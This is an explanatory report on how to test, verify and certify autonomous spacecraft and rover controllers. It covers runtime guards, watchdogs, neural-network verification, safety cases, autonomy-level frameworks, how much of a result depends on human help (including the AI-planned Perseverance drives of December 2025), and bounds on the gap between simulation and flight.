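The prediction is necessary because a vehicle can still be within its limits when a crash has become unavoidable. A car heading for a wall at 160 kilometres an hour, for example, cannot stop in the last half metre. Engineers can work out in advance every combination of position and speed from which the vehicle can still stop. For complicated vehicles that calculation becomes too large, so the guard instead simulates the backup manoeuvre during the flight and checks that it ends somewhere safe. Longer simulations are more sensitive to small measurement errors.

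### A camera that must avoid the Sun

Suppose a spacecraft carries a camera that must point at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The camera is pointing 60 degrees away and turning straight towards the Sun at 1 degree per second. The spacecraft turns by speeding up or slowing down small internal wheels, which can slow the turn by 0.05 degrees per second every second. The camera would take 20 seconds to stop and would turn 10 degrees in that time (1² ÷ (2 × 0.05)). It would end up pointing 50 degrees from the Sun, which is acceptable.

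The guard must brake by 55 degrees for the camera to stop exactly on the limit. If the spacecraft's estimate of its direction may be wrong by a degree, and a command takes a second to act, the guard has to start braking at 57 degrees. A faster turn needs much more room. At 2 degrees per second, the camera takes 40 degrees to stop, so the guard would have to brake at 85 degrees even without those allowances.

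A switching guard does nothing until the last moment, then hands over to a backup controller, which brakes the camera as hard as it can and may put the spacecraft into safe mode. If the guard returned control as soon as the danger had passed, the main controller might turn the camera towards the Sun again, and control would switch back and forth between the two. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the camera has stopped or somebody has reset the system.

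A filtering guard intervenes earlier and more gently. It calculates how many degrees would be left above the limit if the camera braked fully now, and it restricts how fast that margin may shrink. Suppose the margin may shrink by no more than a tenth of its own size per second. For a camera turning at 1 degree per second, with perfect measurements and no delay, the rule gives these limits:

| Angle from the Sun | Margin after full braking | What the guard allows |
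|---|---|---|
| 75° | 20° | Any command, even full acceleration towards the Sun |
| 65° | 10° | A steady turn, but no acceleration |
| 60° | 5° | Braking at half strength or more |
| 55° | 0° | Full braking only |

A guard passes the controller's command through if it is within the limit and otherwise substitutes the nearest allowed command. The learned controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) has a filter of this general type, which receives the turning force the controller requests and outputs a safe one.

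The method works best when the guard has access to the low-level commands. Some controllers issue only target directions and leave the turning to other software, often from a different supplier. A guard that receives only those targets cannot directly limit speed or force, so it has to be more conservative and will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

### What a guard saves in testing

A guard can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a reliability claim. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command in at most one mission in 20, and the guard misses at most one dangerous command in 100. If those failures are independent, the spacecraft is lost in at most about one mission in 2,000. By the formula for faultless trials, testers could support the first figure with 59 simulated missions in which the controller gives no dangerous command, and the second with 299 dangerous commands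 that the guard blocks, each at 95% confidence. Testing the combined figure directly would take nearly 6,000 missions without a loss. Testers can also feed dangerous commands to the guard instead of waiting for the controller to produce them.

The guard doesn't depend on how the controller works, so a team can replace the controller without checking the guard again. This partly solves the problem of software updates, which otherwise reset the count of successful trials. The team still has to repeat the 59 missions to find out how well the new controller does its job.

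Multiplying the failure rates is only valid if the guard and the controller fail for different reasons, but they often share a sensor. If a bad reading leads the controller to turn towards the Sun, the same reading may lead the guard to permit it. The combined failure rate could then be far higher than one in 2,000.

### A watchdog's warning

A guard enforces limits, but it gives no sign that the controller is about to do its job badly. For that, engineers can add a watchdog, which predicts performance and raises an alarm when the prediction falls. (Lutz and colleagues also call their drone device a watchdog, although it does the work of a guard.)

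Hobbs and colleagues used a watchdog to monitor a neural network that chose where a shoebox-sized satellite should point a sensor. The network had to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model fitted to simulated runs. It uses the intermediate values inside the network to estimate how likely the network is to meet both requirements. It also calculates how much the current situation differs from the simulated runs, because its estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

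During the flight test, the Sun moved towards the target direction and the network turned the sensor away. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor was more than 30 degrees from its target but still far enough from the Sun. The performance predicted by the watchdog had begun to fall nearly six minutes earlier, at about 900 seconds, and the watchdog classified the situation as familiar. With that much notice, a spacecraft could reschedule an observation or switch to another controller.

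This is one event, so it doesn't show how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. The engineers also describe evaluating the model on mission data, not using its warning to change what the satellite did.

It is also unclear how much the watchdog's predictions depended on access to the network's internals. If the Sun is 10 degrees from the target, a sensor that stays 45 degrees from the Sun must be at least 35 degrees from the target. No controller can meet both requirements when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target. If that was the situation, the network acted correctly, and a program given the Sun's position could have predicted the miss by simple geometry. A watchdog would be more impressive if it predicted failures that a good controller could have avoided.

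### What a proof can cover

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case within stated assumptions, while a test covers only the cases that somebody runs. It can therefore find errors that thousands of runs miss, as it did in Remote Agent. Freed and colleagues describe a controlled experiment on the software of K9, a NASA research rover, in which three analysis methods each outperformed ordinary testing in some way, especially at finding errors in the timing between processes. Engineers then combined two of the methods, using one tool to generate every possible plan up to a certain size and the other to check that the rover's software carried out each plan in the right order. In an early experiment, passing messages between tasks through a single queue also made the software easier to verify and removed several timing errors.

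A neural network is harder to analyse because its behaviour comes from many learned weights rather than readable rules. Engineers can still state a rule for its inputs and outputs and try to prove that the network always satisfies it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses a network that lands a simulated rocket and has 100 neurons in its hidden layers. One rule covers a rocket tilted by between 6 and 20 degrees and not yet swinging back. After certain previous commands, the network must angle the main engine or fire a side thruster in a specified direction. Satisfying this rule does not guarantee that the rocket will reach the landing platform.

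To prove that a whole manoeuvre is safe, engineers have to analyse the network and the spacecraft together. They start with a range of possible positions and speeds, calculate a range that contains every state the spacecraft could reach one step later, and repeat this for each step. If none of the ranges includes a forbidden state, the manoeuvre is safe from every starting point in the initial range. But each range also includes some states that the spacecraft could never reach, and this excess grows with each step. Eventually a range may include a forbidden state that the spacecraft would never reach, and the calculation then can't show whether the manoeuvre is safe. Splitting the range into smaller pieces reduces the excess but takes longer.

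Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard problems of this kind. Their own tool did best, certifying six of the eight problems in which the requirement is true. One of those six was a spacecraft attitude controller whose state takes six numbers to describe, and the proof covered three seconds of motion. None of the tools could certify a two-dimensional spacecraft docking over 40 steps, whose state takes only four numbers, or a quadrotor drone, whose state takes 12. Perseverance's planner deals with a whole Martian day, so proofs about networks are still far from covering a mission.

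The proofs also concern a model of the spacecraft, so they may not hold if the real thrusters are weaker than the model assumes. Engineers can allow for a range of thruster strengths, but this makes the calculation harder.

Another option is to give the network a smaller job. In the docking study in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a conventional controller calculates the thrust and the network only adds a correction. A guard goes further, because engineers can prove properties of the guard without proving anything about the network.

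### A safety case for a rendezvous

A safety case organises these different kinds of evidence into an argument, which is easier to judge than a collection of separate reports. The argument starts from a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so reviewers can challenge a particular step.

Take a spacecraft that approaches a satellite to refuel it, with a neural network in control and nobody supervising. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a guard that would suit it, one that filters the controller's thruster commands. The main claim might be that the spacecraft will not collide with the satellite before the final docking. A short case for it could look like this:

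| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| From any state the guard permits, the spacecraft can retreat to a safe orbit. | A proof based on the equations of motion, with allowances for weak thrusters | A stuck thruster outside those allowances |
| The guard always acts in time. | Analysis of its code, and tests on the flight processor under heavy load | Another program that blocks the processor |
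| The measured distance and speed are accurate enough. | Calibration, two different sensors, and fault injection | Glare that misleads both sensors |
| The limits cover every likely way of colliding. | A review of hazards by specialists, and simulated approaches | A loose cable or antenna that nobody listed |

The safe orbit in the first row is possible. In the simplified equations that engineers use for such approaches, a spacecraft with the right speed circles the satellite in an ellipse without using its engines. If the ellipse is wide enough, the spacecraft can wait there for as long as necessary.

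The table shows how the claims depend on one another. If a reviewer finds that glare can mislead both sensors, the proof in the first row is still mathematically correct, but it no longer shows that the satellite is protected, because the guard may be acting on a wrong estimate of the spacecraft's state. The case also doesn't cover whether the network can dock, which needs a separate claim, and most of the evidence for that claim would come from behavioural tests.

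The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it. A team that wants to fly its mission will look for evidence that the system is safe, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look complete. Agencies can reduce this risk by appointing reviewers to look for what the safety case leaves out.

### Readiness levels and agency guidance

NASA's usual scale of technology readiness was designed for things like engines and antennas, and it takes for granted that a competent person is in charge. In 2019 the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, set up a group to work on autonomy. Its proposal, the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, rates a system on two separate scales of nine levels. One measures how far developers have built and tested the system, and the other how far people find its performance acceptable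 and understandable. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the first scale with a neural network for docking. Some of the levels are:

| Level | Readiness | Who accepts and understands the performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Research code docks a very simple simulated spacecraft | The designer |
| 4 | The software docks in a detailed simulation that includes contact | A tester, in several conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
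| 5 | It controls robots on the ground that stand in for spacecraft | An operator, in simulation |
| 7 | It flies in orbit and practises on a simulated target | An operator, in the operational environment |
| 9 | It has succeeded in missions for several programmes | All its operators, in many conditions |

A system can be at different levels on the trust and readiness scales. Operators may be overconfident in a system with high trust and low readiness, or leave a ready system unused if trust is low. The readiness scale includes runtime assurance at levels 7 and 9, but only as an optional addition.

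The second scale measures opinion, which can be wrong. Operators could all accept a system that has a rare fatal fault, just as Remote Agent's managers accepted a program that would deadlock. The top level may also be unreachable in practice if one experienced operator remains unconvinced. The definitions need some editing too, because level 6 requires code that meets every standard for flight software, but level 7 requires only early prototypes, in the same words as level 3.

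Older guidance fits machine learning awkwardly. Under NASA's handbook for systems engineers, as Hobbs and colleagues summarise it, a team must qualify a design only once, however many copies it builds, unless the design changes. If engineers retrain a network with data from its first year in orbit, the network may behave differently even if the program around it is identical. On a strict reading, they have changed the design and should qualify it again.

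In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three ways of training a network. At present, engineers train it on the ground, test it and fly it unchanged. They may later retrain it on the ground and send up new versions, each of which they could test first. If a spacecraft eventually learns in orbit, it will change its own behaviour with little or no chance for anyone to test the result, so safety will depend heavily on guards and watchdogs. Nobody has yet established how to verify such a system.

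### Where guards fall short

A guard enforces only the limits that someone has written down. The UH-1 helicopter's two badly placed landing spots met every requirement in its program, so a guard with the same requirements would have approved both. Supporters can answer that the list of limits improves with every test and flight, and that a few limits, such as those on collisions, power and heat, cover many of the ways to lose a spacecraft. This answer works well for a satellite in open space but less well for a robot exploring unfamiliar ground.

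The guard may also rely on a faulty sensor. If the spacecraft's measured direction is wrong by 10 degrees, a guard that keeps the camera at an apparent 45 degrees from the Sun could let it point as close as 35 degrees without recording a violation. The designers of Auto GCAS worried that a bad navigation reading might make the system roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so they required the system to stay off whenever a subsystem it relied on had failed. That is sensible with a pilot on board, but a spacecraft would lose its protection when it was already in trouble. The spacecraft needs a second source of information, such as a simple light sensor that gives a rough direction to the Sun, and a rule to act on whichever reading puts the camera closer to the Sun.

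Limits can also conflict. Turning a camera away from the Sun may also turn the solar panels away from it, or the antenna away from Earth. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) includes a simulated run that broke the limits on pointing, communication and battery charge together. A guard that filters commands can apply several limits at once, but sometimes no command satisfies them all, so the designers have to decide in advance which limit matters least.

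False alarms are another drawback. The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find the right moment to intervene, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They then set the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. On a distant spacecraft, an unnecessary intervention would not annoy a pilot, but it may result in the loss of an observation or, during an engine burn, the mission.

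The F-16 also had a person on board who could take back control after Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive. A guard on an unsupervised spacecraft has to return control to the same program that caused the problem, and that program may well cause it again. The spacecraft could avoid every danger and never finish its work. A milder version of this happened to Perseverance when its slip limits stopped it at the sandy ripple.

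Hobbs and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the backup should be a simpler controller that can complete the mission, so that an intervention does not end in safe mode. For decades, engineers have had reliable controllers of this kind for pointing cameras, but there may be no simple controller for choosing where a rover should go when its planned route is blocked. A team that wrote one would have to test whether it could do the job, just as it would test the network.

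## How much of an autonomous result depends on people

A test of whether an AI system can run a mission unsupervised has to separate the system's work from that of the people around it. Those people may have chosen a task they expected it to manage, marked the dangerous ground on its map, corrected its plan before it set off, or rescued it halfway through. If an agency removes its operators, the system loses all of this help and may fail at some tasks it previously completed.

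Human help before a mission is easier to overlook than help during it, such as when Remote Agent's developers ended the run after noticing that the engine was still on. Castano and colleagues studied a Neptune mission in which the spacecraft would plan its own observations, and worked out what people would still do for it. Before a flyby, scientists could rank more goals than the spacecraft had time for, and the team would simulate what the onboard software might do with them. If some of the simulated plans came too close to a limit, the team would find out why, adjust the goals and simulate again. The flyby might then need no commands from Earth, partly because people had already removed many of the likely failures.

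### The NIST framework

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops on how to describe the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the resulting framework, which has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The group did not want to rate a machine on independence alone, because a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash, would then score very highly even though its job is simple and its surroundings hardly change.

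Mission complexity depends on factors such as the number of subtasks, the precision required and how much the vehicle has to plan for itself. To measure environmental complexity, the group proposed dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its task. The ratio is 1 on a flat, empty field, where every move serves the task, and infinite if no move does. The group recognised that this ratio doesn't fully measure difficulty, since a railway and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1 although the tunnel is harder to get through.

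Human independence combines several measures, including the share of the mission that people spend intervening, the share of the plan that they prepare, and their workload. The full scale runs from 0 to 10, and the group described five points on it:

| Level | What people do | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive the vehicle by remote control | All of it |
| 1 | Make the decisions and provide waypoints | 66–95% |
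| 4 | Approve decisions and set tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 7 | Set strategic goals and receive reports | 6–35% |
| 10 | Hardly anything | Close to zero |

Perseverance is hard to place on this scale. People usually give the rover waypoints, which suggests level 1. But they cannot intervene while it is driving, so if only interaction during the drive counts, it belongs near level 10. If daily planning also counts, 6.5 hours out of a 24.6-hour sol is about 26%, which suggests level 7. That calculation counts the planning team as one person. Ten people working for 6.5 hours put in 65 person-hours, and the scale has no level for interaction time more than two and a half times the length of the sol.

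Huang and colleagues suggested averaging the separate measures, weighted by importance, but recognised that an average can mislead. A robot with poor perception cannot use advanced tactics, so in that case they preferred the lower of the two scores. Most of the group also thought a single number for all three axes would be too crude, because a total of 15 could describe either a robot that scores 5 on each axis or one that does a difficult mission in easy surroundings.

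None of the axes directly measures how well the system performs. A rover that drives into a ditch without human help is still fully independent. The group expected each mission's goals to specify the required performance. It also discussed adding a fourth axis for the machine's own capabilities, but left the question open.

### European levels and hands-on time

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common standards for European space projects, takes a simpler approach in its current standard for operating uncrewed spacecraft. ECSS (2025) distinguishes four levels of autonomy in carrying out a mission:

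| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission |
|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls it in real time, with a few stored commands for safety |
| E2 | It follows a schedule of commands that the ground prepared |
| E3 | It responds to events and runs procedures stored on board |
| E4 | It receives goals and replans to reach them |

These levels are easy to apply because they depend on which functions a spacecraft has. The older Mars rovers' fixed timetables fit E2, and Remote Agent fits E4. But Remote Agent would still have fit E4 while its executive was deadlocked, because the levels do not measure whether the functions work.

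The levels also apply only to nominal operations, when nothing has gone wrong. A spacecraft could replan its observations well, go into safe mode at every fault and still qualify for E4. ECSS covers faults in separate requirements. It also requires a minimum number of days of normal operation without contact with the ground, typically ten for a deep-space mission, plus any period when the Sun blocks communication. This is useful to test because nobody can help the spacecraft during those days. However, ECSS limits the standard to normal operation and contingencies that the designers have defined in advance.

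Hands-on time is a more direct measure of how much help a vehicle needs. Young, Yetter and Guynn, in *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, define it as the share of a pilot's time that an uncrewed aircraft needs to fly safely. They set it at 100% for plain remote control, 80% with a basic autopilot, 50% for an aircraft that carries out preprogrammed tasks and 20% for one that makes routine decisions. A fully autonomous aircraft needs less than 5%. At the highest level, a group of cooperating aircraft needs at most one operator's full attention. Young later used these levels in his Turing-style tests.

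The percentages are nominal values for each level, so testers still have to measure what a particular aircraft needs on a particular mission. They also cover only the pilot. In the same paper, Young and colleagues assume a typical crew of five per aircraft on each shift: two vehicle operators, an engineer, a payload specialist and a mission planner. A hands-on time of 50% means half of one person's shift, and it could fall to 5% without reducing the rest of the crew's work.

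eVTOL News objects to graded scales altogether, on the grounds that a system either does a task by itself or has supervision, with nothing in between. That is too blunt for a whole mission, which usually mixes the two, but it is a good rule for individual tasks. Instead of arguing about whether a rover is at level 4 or level 7, testers can list the tasks in a drive and record who or what did each one.

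### The December 2025 drives

Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025 are a good case for such a list. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second, following routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the work. JPL's engineers gave the model slope data and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera in orbit around Mars. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

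Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the result, reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers made what Anthropic calls minor changes. For example, they divided the route more finely than the model had in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because they could see the ripples better in images taken from the ground, which the model had not received.

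If this account is right, JPL's own description needs some qualification. JPL states that the model created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same imagery and data that those planners use, but the drivers changed the route and had pictures that the model lacked. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* goes further and describes the route as "planned and executed entirely" by the model, although the model had finished its work before the rover moved. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, more accurately describes drives planned with the help of AI.

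The two accounts together suggest this division of the work:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Collecting the driving data and experience | People |
| Finding hazards in the orbital images and slope data | Model |
| Drawing the route and writing the commands | Model |
| Refining the route between the ripples | People |
| Checking the commands in simulation | People, using the digital twin |
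| Steering around obstacles between waypoints | The rover's own navigation software |

Neither JPL nor Anthropic says who chose the destinations, but presumably the rover's team did. The model did a substantial share of the work, including a job that normally takes trained specialists. It planned two routes that experts were willing to use after small corrections, and the rover completed both.

The two drives did not show what would have happened without the corrections. The rover might have passed between the ripples just as easily on the original route, or it might have stopped in the sand. Two drives are also weak evidence of how often the model would plan a bad route. Even if both had been unaided, the formula for faultless trials would support a claim of only about 22% reliability at 95% confidence.

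The rover's navigation software can make up for a mediocre route. The software found its own way through the boulders of Snowdrift Peak, so the rover might have completed the December drives with much cruder instructions. To find out how much the model contributed, engineers could simulate the same drives with a straight line to the destination and leave the obstacles to the navigation software. They could also have a person and the model each plan the same past drives from the same images, then ask other drivers to correct both sets of plans without knowing which was which. The number and seriousness of the corrections would be much better evidence of how well the model plans than the distance covered.

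According to Anthropic, the engineers estimated that the model would halve route-planning time. Route planning is only part of the team's day. If it takes two of the 6.5 hours, halving it saves about 15% of the total. A proper measurement would also subtract any extra time people spend preparing data for the model and checking its routes.

### When 95 successes may be 83

Help during a run affects the success rate. Suppose a system completes 95 of 100 tasks, but 12 of those successes come after an intervention, meaning that somebody changed what the system was doing or rescued it. The system completed 83 tasks alone, and nobody knows how many of the other 12 it would have completed, because the operators didn't wait to find out. Its unassisted success rate is therefore between 83% and 95%.

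The upper limit assumes that the five failed tasks would have failed even if no operator had stepped in. If an operator's intervention might have caused one of those failures, the upper limit rises to 96%.

Running more tasks of the same kind would not narrow the range. Even 10,000 tasks with the same proportions would leave it at 83% to 95%, because the uncertainty comes from the operators' decisions to help. To reduce it, testers have to withhold help, which they can do only where failure is harmless, such as in a simulator or a test yard on Earth. When the UH-1 helicopter chose a landing spot too close to people, for example, its safety pilot could hardly have let it continue.

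Suppose the testers recreate eight of the 12 cases in a simulator and let the system handle each one without help. It completes six and fails two. It now has 89 unassisted successes and four cases remain unknown, so the range narrows to between 89% and 93%. If the testers can recreate only some of the cases, they should pick them at random, because otherwise they may choose the mildest ones and make the system look better than it is.

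The 100 tasks are also only a sample of those the system might face. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence widens the original range to about 74–98% and the narrower one to about 81–97%. Running more tasks reduces this part of the uncertainty. A good test programme therefore needs both many tasks and some runs in which nobody helps.

The testers can build this into a simulator from the start. Operators watch as usual and press a button when they would intervene, but the button only records the time. The run continues, so the testers learn whether the system needed help. If it recovers in nine of every ten cases in which someone pressed the button, the operators probably tend to intervene too soon.

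### Counting the help

The number of interventions is a poor measure by itself. In a month, one system may need ten three-minute approvals, which take half an hour of human work, while another needs a single intervention that occupies five engineers for a full day, or 40 hours of work.

A count of interventions also leaves out anything people do before the start. The drivers changed the route for the December drives in advance, so a log of the drives alone would not include their corrections. Testers can measure this work in operator hours if they record the hours of everyone involved, with separate totals for preparation, supervision during the run, and recovery and analysis afterwards. Preparation time may fall with practice, or because the team can reuse maps and settings. If it does not fall, the system may only have moved human work from the run to the preparation.

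Huang and colleagues included workload in human independence but had not settled how to measure it. They considered the number of screens an operator has to handle, the number of mouse clicks, and how long the operator can look away. The last is especially relevant to space, where operators cannot watch continuously. ECSS similarly has designers specify a period in which ground operators never need to react. Testers could extend that period step by step and see when the success rate starts to fall.

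Testers can measure most of the other help by removing one contribution at a time. They might run the same simulated drives with and without the zones that people mark on the map, then with and without human corrections to the plan. If success falls from 95% to 93% without the zones but to 70% without the corrections, the agency knows it still needs people to correct the plan.

### What a test report should contain

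A report on an autonomous system needs at least six kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Success by type of condition | Attempts and unassisted successes for each kind of terrain, fault and mission phase |
| Interventions and operator hours | The number, reason and length of interventions, and everyone's hours before, during and after the run |
| Fault detection and recovery | Time to detection, accuracy of the diagnosis, false alarms, and whether the mission continued |
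| Resource margins | The lowest levels of battery charge, fuel and spare time during the run |
| Respect for limits | Every breach, every near miss, and every time a guard overrode the controller |
| Requests for help | Those that were necessary, those that were not, and the occasions when the system should have asked but did not |

Testers should report detection and recovery rates separately. If they inject 40 faults and the system detects 38, its detection rate is 95%. If it then continues the mission after 25 of those faults and enters safe mode after the other 13, it has recovered from only about 63% of the original 40. For a mission that nobody will supervise, testers should count those 13 cases as failures.

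Margins show how close a success came to failure. If one rover finishes its day with 30% of its battery charge and another with 2%, both have completed the task, but the second might have failed on a colder day. Overrides by an onboard guard are a similar warning about the controller. A mission saved by the guard still counts as an unassisted success, because the guard is part of the spacecraft, but it may not catch the controller's next mistake.

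### Asking for help at the right time

A system that recognises when it needs help can be safer than a more capable one that does not, provided somebody is there to answer. The NIST framework includes a scale for how a system communicates with people. A system at the bottom relies on people to decide what it should communicate, while one at the top identifies the right person and negotiates. Because the scale rates only how well a system communicates, a system could reach the top and still ask for help at the wrong times.

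Testers can measure its judgement by comparing its requests with what happens when they withhold help. In this example, the system would fail 20 of 100 simulated tasks without assistance:

| | Help was necessary | Help was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The system asked | 16 | 8 |
| The system did not ask | 4 | 72 |

The system asked for help in 80% of the cases in which it needed it, and a third of its 24 requests were unnecessary. The report has to give both figures because a system could catch every case by asking for help with all 100 tasks, though 80 of those requests would waste somebody's time. It could also avoid unnecessary requests by never asking, but it would then fail all 20 difficult tasks.

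The request also has to come early enough for an answer to arrive. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a request sent half an hour before the rover's battery runs out is too late, and the testers should count it as missed. The rover has much more time if it can stop safely and wait.

ECSS has sensible rules for the simpler cases. A fault that one part of the spacecraft cannot handle passes to the next level up, and finally to the ground. The software must not react to a single reading, because it could be a glitch, and engineers must set its limits with enough margin to avoid false alarms. An anomaly report must include the time and the data that led to it, so that people can start work without asking for more information.

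These rules work when a fault produces an abnormal reading. They would not have helped the rover Zoë with its mistake about kaolinite, because Zoë could have asked for help only if it had detected that its explanation was doubtful. Testers should include cases like this, in which every reading is normal but the system's interpretation is wrong, because a system that asks for help only when a reading crosses a limit will miss them.

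## Whether simulation predicts behaviour in flight

Most of the figures in a test report have to come from simulation, and they are useful only if they transfer to the real mission. Engineers have recently flown several controllers trained entirely in simulation, which provides some direct evidence of how well simulated results transfer, at least for short tests and simple tasks.

### What a simulator leaves out

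A simulator calculates how a spacecraft will move from equations for its mass, its motors and the forces acting on it. The basic equations are very accurate. Most errors come from effects that the model simplifies or leaves out, such as friction in a bearing, noise in a sensor, the delay before a motor responds and the wear of parts. Subsystems also affect one another. For example, a heater may take power that a motor needs, or a busy processor may send a command late.

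Some of these omissions are deliberate. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a controller that learns by trial and error needs thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the model has to be quick to compute. Researchers have not yet settled how detailed the model should be. A learned controller may also rely on something true only in the simulator, such as a wheel that always responds at once.

The usual remedy is to change the simulator slightly from run to run, giving the spacecraft a different mass or a noisier sensor. The controller then has to work for a range of spacecraft, which the engineers hope includes the real one. This covers only the quantities that the engineers thought to vary.

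Physical tests add disturbances that nobody had to program. In some laboratories, robotic arms carry mock satellites, with one metre of floor representing a kilometre of space. If an arm misses its position by a centimetre, the controller must handle an error of 10 metres. This is a severe test, but the friction and air resistance in a laboratory differ from the disturbances the spacecraft will meet in orbit.

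### Why a recording is not enough

Replaying sensor data from an earlier flight is a limited substitute for a simulator, because a controller's actions affect what its sensors measure next and a recording can't reflect those actions. If the recorded spacecraft turned left and the new controller commands a right turn, the next reading will still show a left turn.

Testing a controller against a recording also hides small errors. Suppose every command turns the spacecraft 0.1 degrees too far. Against a recording, each command looks almost perfect, because the next reading shows where the original spacecraft was pointing. In flight, the errors could add up to 10 degrees after 100 commands, and the spacecraft would be pointing at a part of the sky that isn't in the recording.

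Hobbs and colleagues criticise traditional spacecraft testing for often using recorded data, which can confirm that the software runs but not that its decisions have good results. They want every stage of testing to use a closed loop, in which a simulator calculates the next reading in response to each action. Recordings are still suitable for software that only observes, such as a program that finds rocks in photographs.

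### How much worse flight can be

Suppose a controller fails in 0.1% of simulated missions. There is a mathematical limit on how much more often it can fail in flight, provided one knows how much the simulated and real missions differ. Each is a distribution, which assigns a probability to everything that could happen. The limit is

P(failure in flight) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Failure is one of the possible events, so its probability can't differ by more than *d*.

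To calculate the distance, one adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the total. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the equivalent formula for continuous quantities, with a robot in a simulator and in a laboratory as an example. A simpler case is a rover that meets three kinds of ground:

| Ground | Probability in simulation | Probability on Mars | Difference |
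|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Loose | 9.9% | 9.9% | None |
| Deep sand | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 4 percentage points, so the distance is half that, 2%. If the rover always gets stuck in deep sand and never anywhere else, it fails in 0.1% of simulated missions and 2.1% of real ones, which is the worst case the limit allows. If the extra 2% had been loose ground, which the rover can cross, it would still have failed in only 0.1% of real missions.

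If the engineers reduce simulated failures from 0.1% to 0.01%, the guaranteed upper limit on failures in flight falls only from 2.1% to 2.01%. To lower it further, they need a more accurate simulator or evidence that the differences between the simulator and flight are harmless.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives limits on a robot's failure probability that hold however complicated the robot is. The basic version requires the simulator to represent reality exactly. The paper also shows how to widen the limits to allow for a difference between the simulator and reality, but the user has to specify that difference.

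### Why the distance is hard to measure

In one example, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses data to estimate the distance between simulated and real behaviour at about 0.129. With a distance that large, a simulated failure rate of 0.1% would guarantee only that the real rate is below 13%. Even data from the real system may not predict how it will behave on its next mission, which may involve situations that earlier missions did not.

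Another obstacle is the number of flights required. To confirm the 2.1% in the rover example directly, at 95% confidence, an agency would need to fly 142 real missions without a failure, and with that flight record it would have little need for the simulator for this purpose.

The distance also counts differences that don't matter. If a simulated thermometer always reads a hundredth of a degree too high, no simulated set of readings exactly matches a real one, so the distance is 1 and the limit is useless. Engineers can avoid this by comparing only broad outcomes, such as whether the battery stayed above a certain charge, but they then have to know in advance which differences matter.

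Some researchers measure the gap between simulation and reality as the largest difference between the motion the simulator predicts and the motion of the real system. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes finding this maximum over every possible starting state and command as probably impossible. Its method instead uses the largest difference in a random sample, which can rise but not fall as the sample grows. By its formula, after 59 comparisons testers can be 95% confident that the difference will be no larger than the sample's largest in at least 95% of similar cases, but they still don't know how large it could be in the rest.

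*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single figure with an allowance that depends on the system's state and the command, so engineers could be more cautious where the simulator is poor. However, the confidence falls as they combine more allowances. If they are 98% confident in each of six quantities that describe a turning satellite, the method guarantees only 88% confidence in all six together.

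### From ground tests to a satellite in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues compare in detail the ground tests and the flight of their Sun-avoiding neural network. The network chose where a small satellite should point its sensor, and the satellite's existing control system carried out the turns.

The engineers trained the network in a textbook model of the satellite's motion and ran thousands of tests in it. Some tests tried combinations of conditions, and others searched for situations that would make the network fail. They then used a more detailed simulation based on the actual satellite. In ten further tests, the network ran on the same type of processor as the spacecraft's, connected to that simulation. In eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, they added a duplicate of the satellite's control board, which drove physical reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the satellite).

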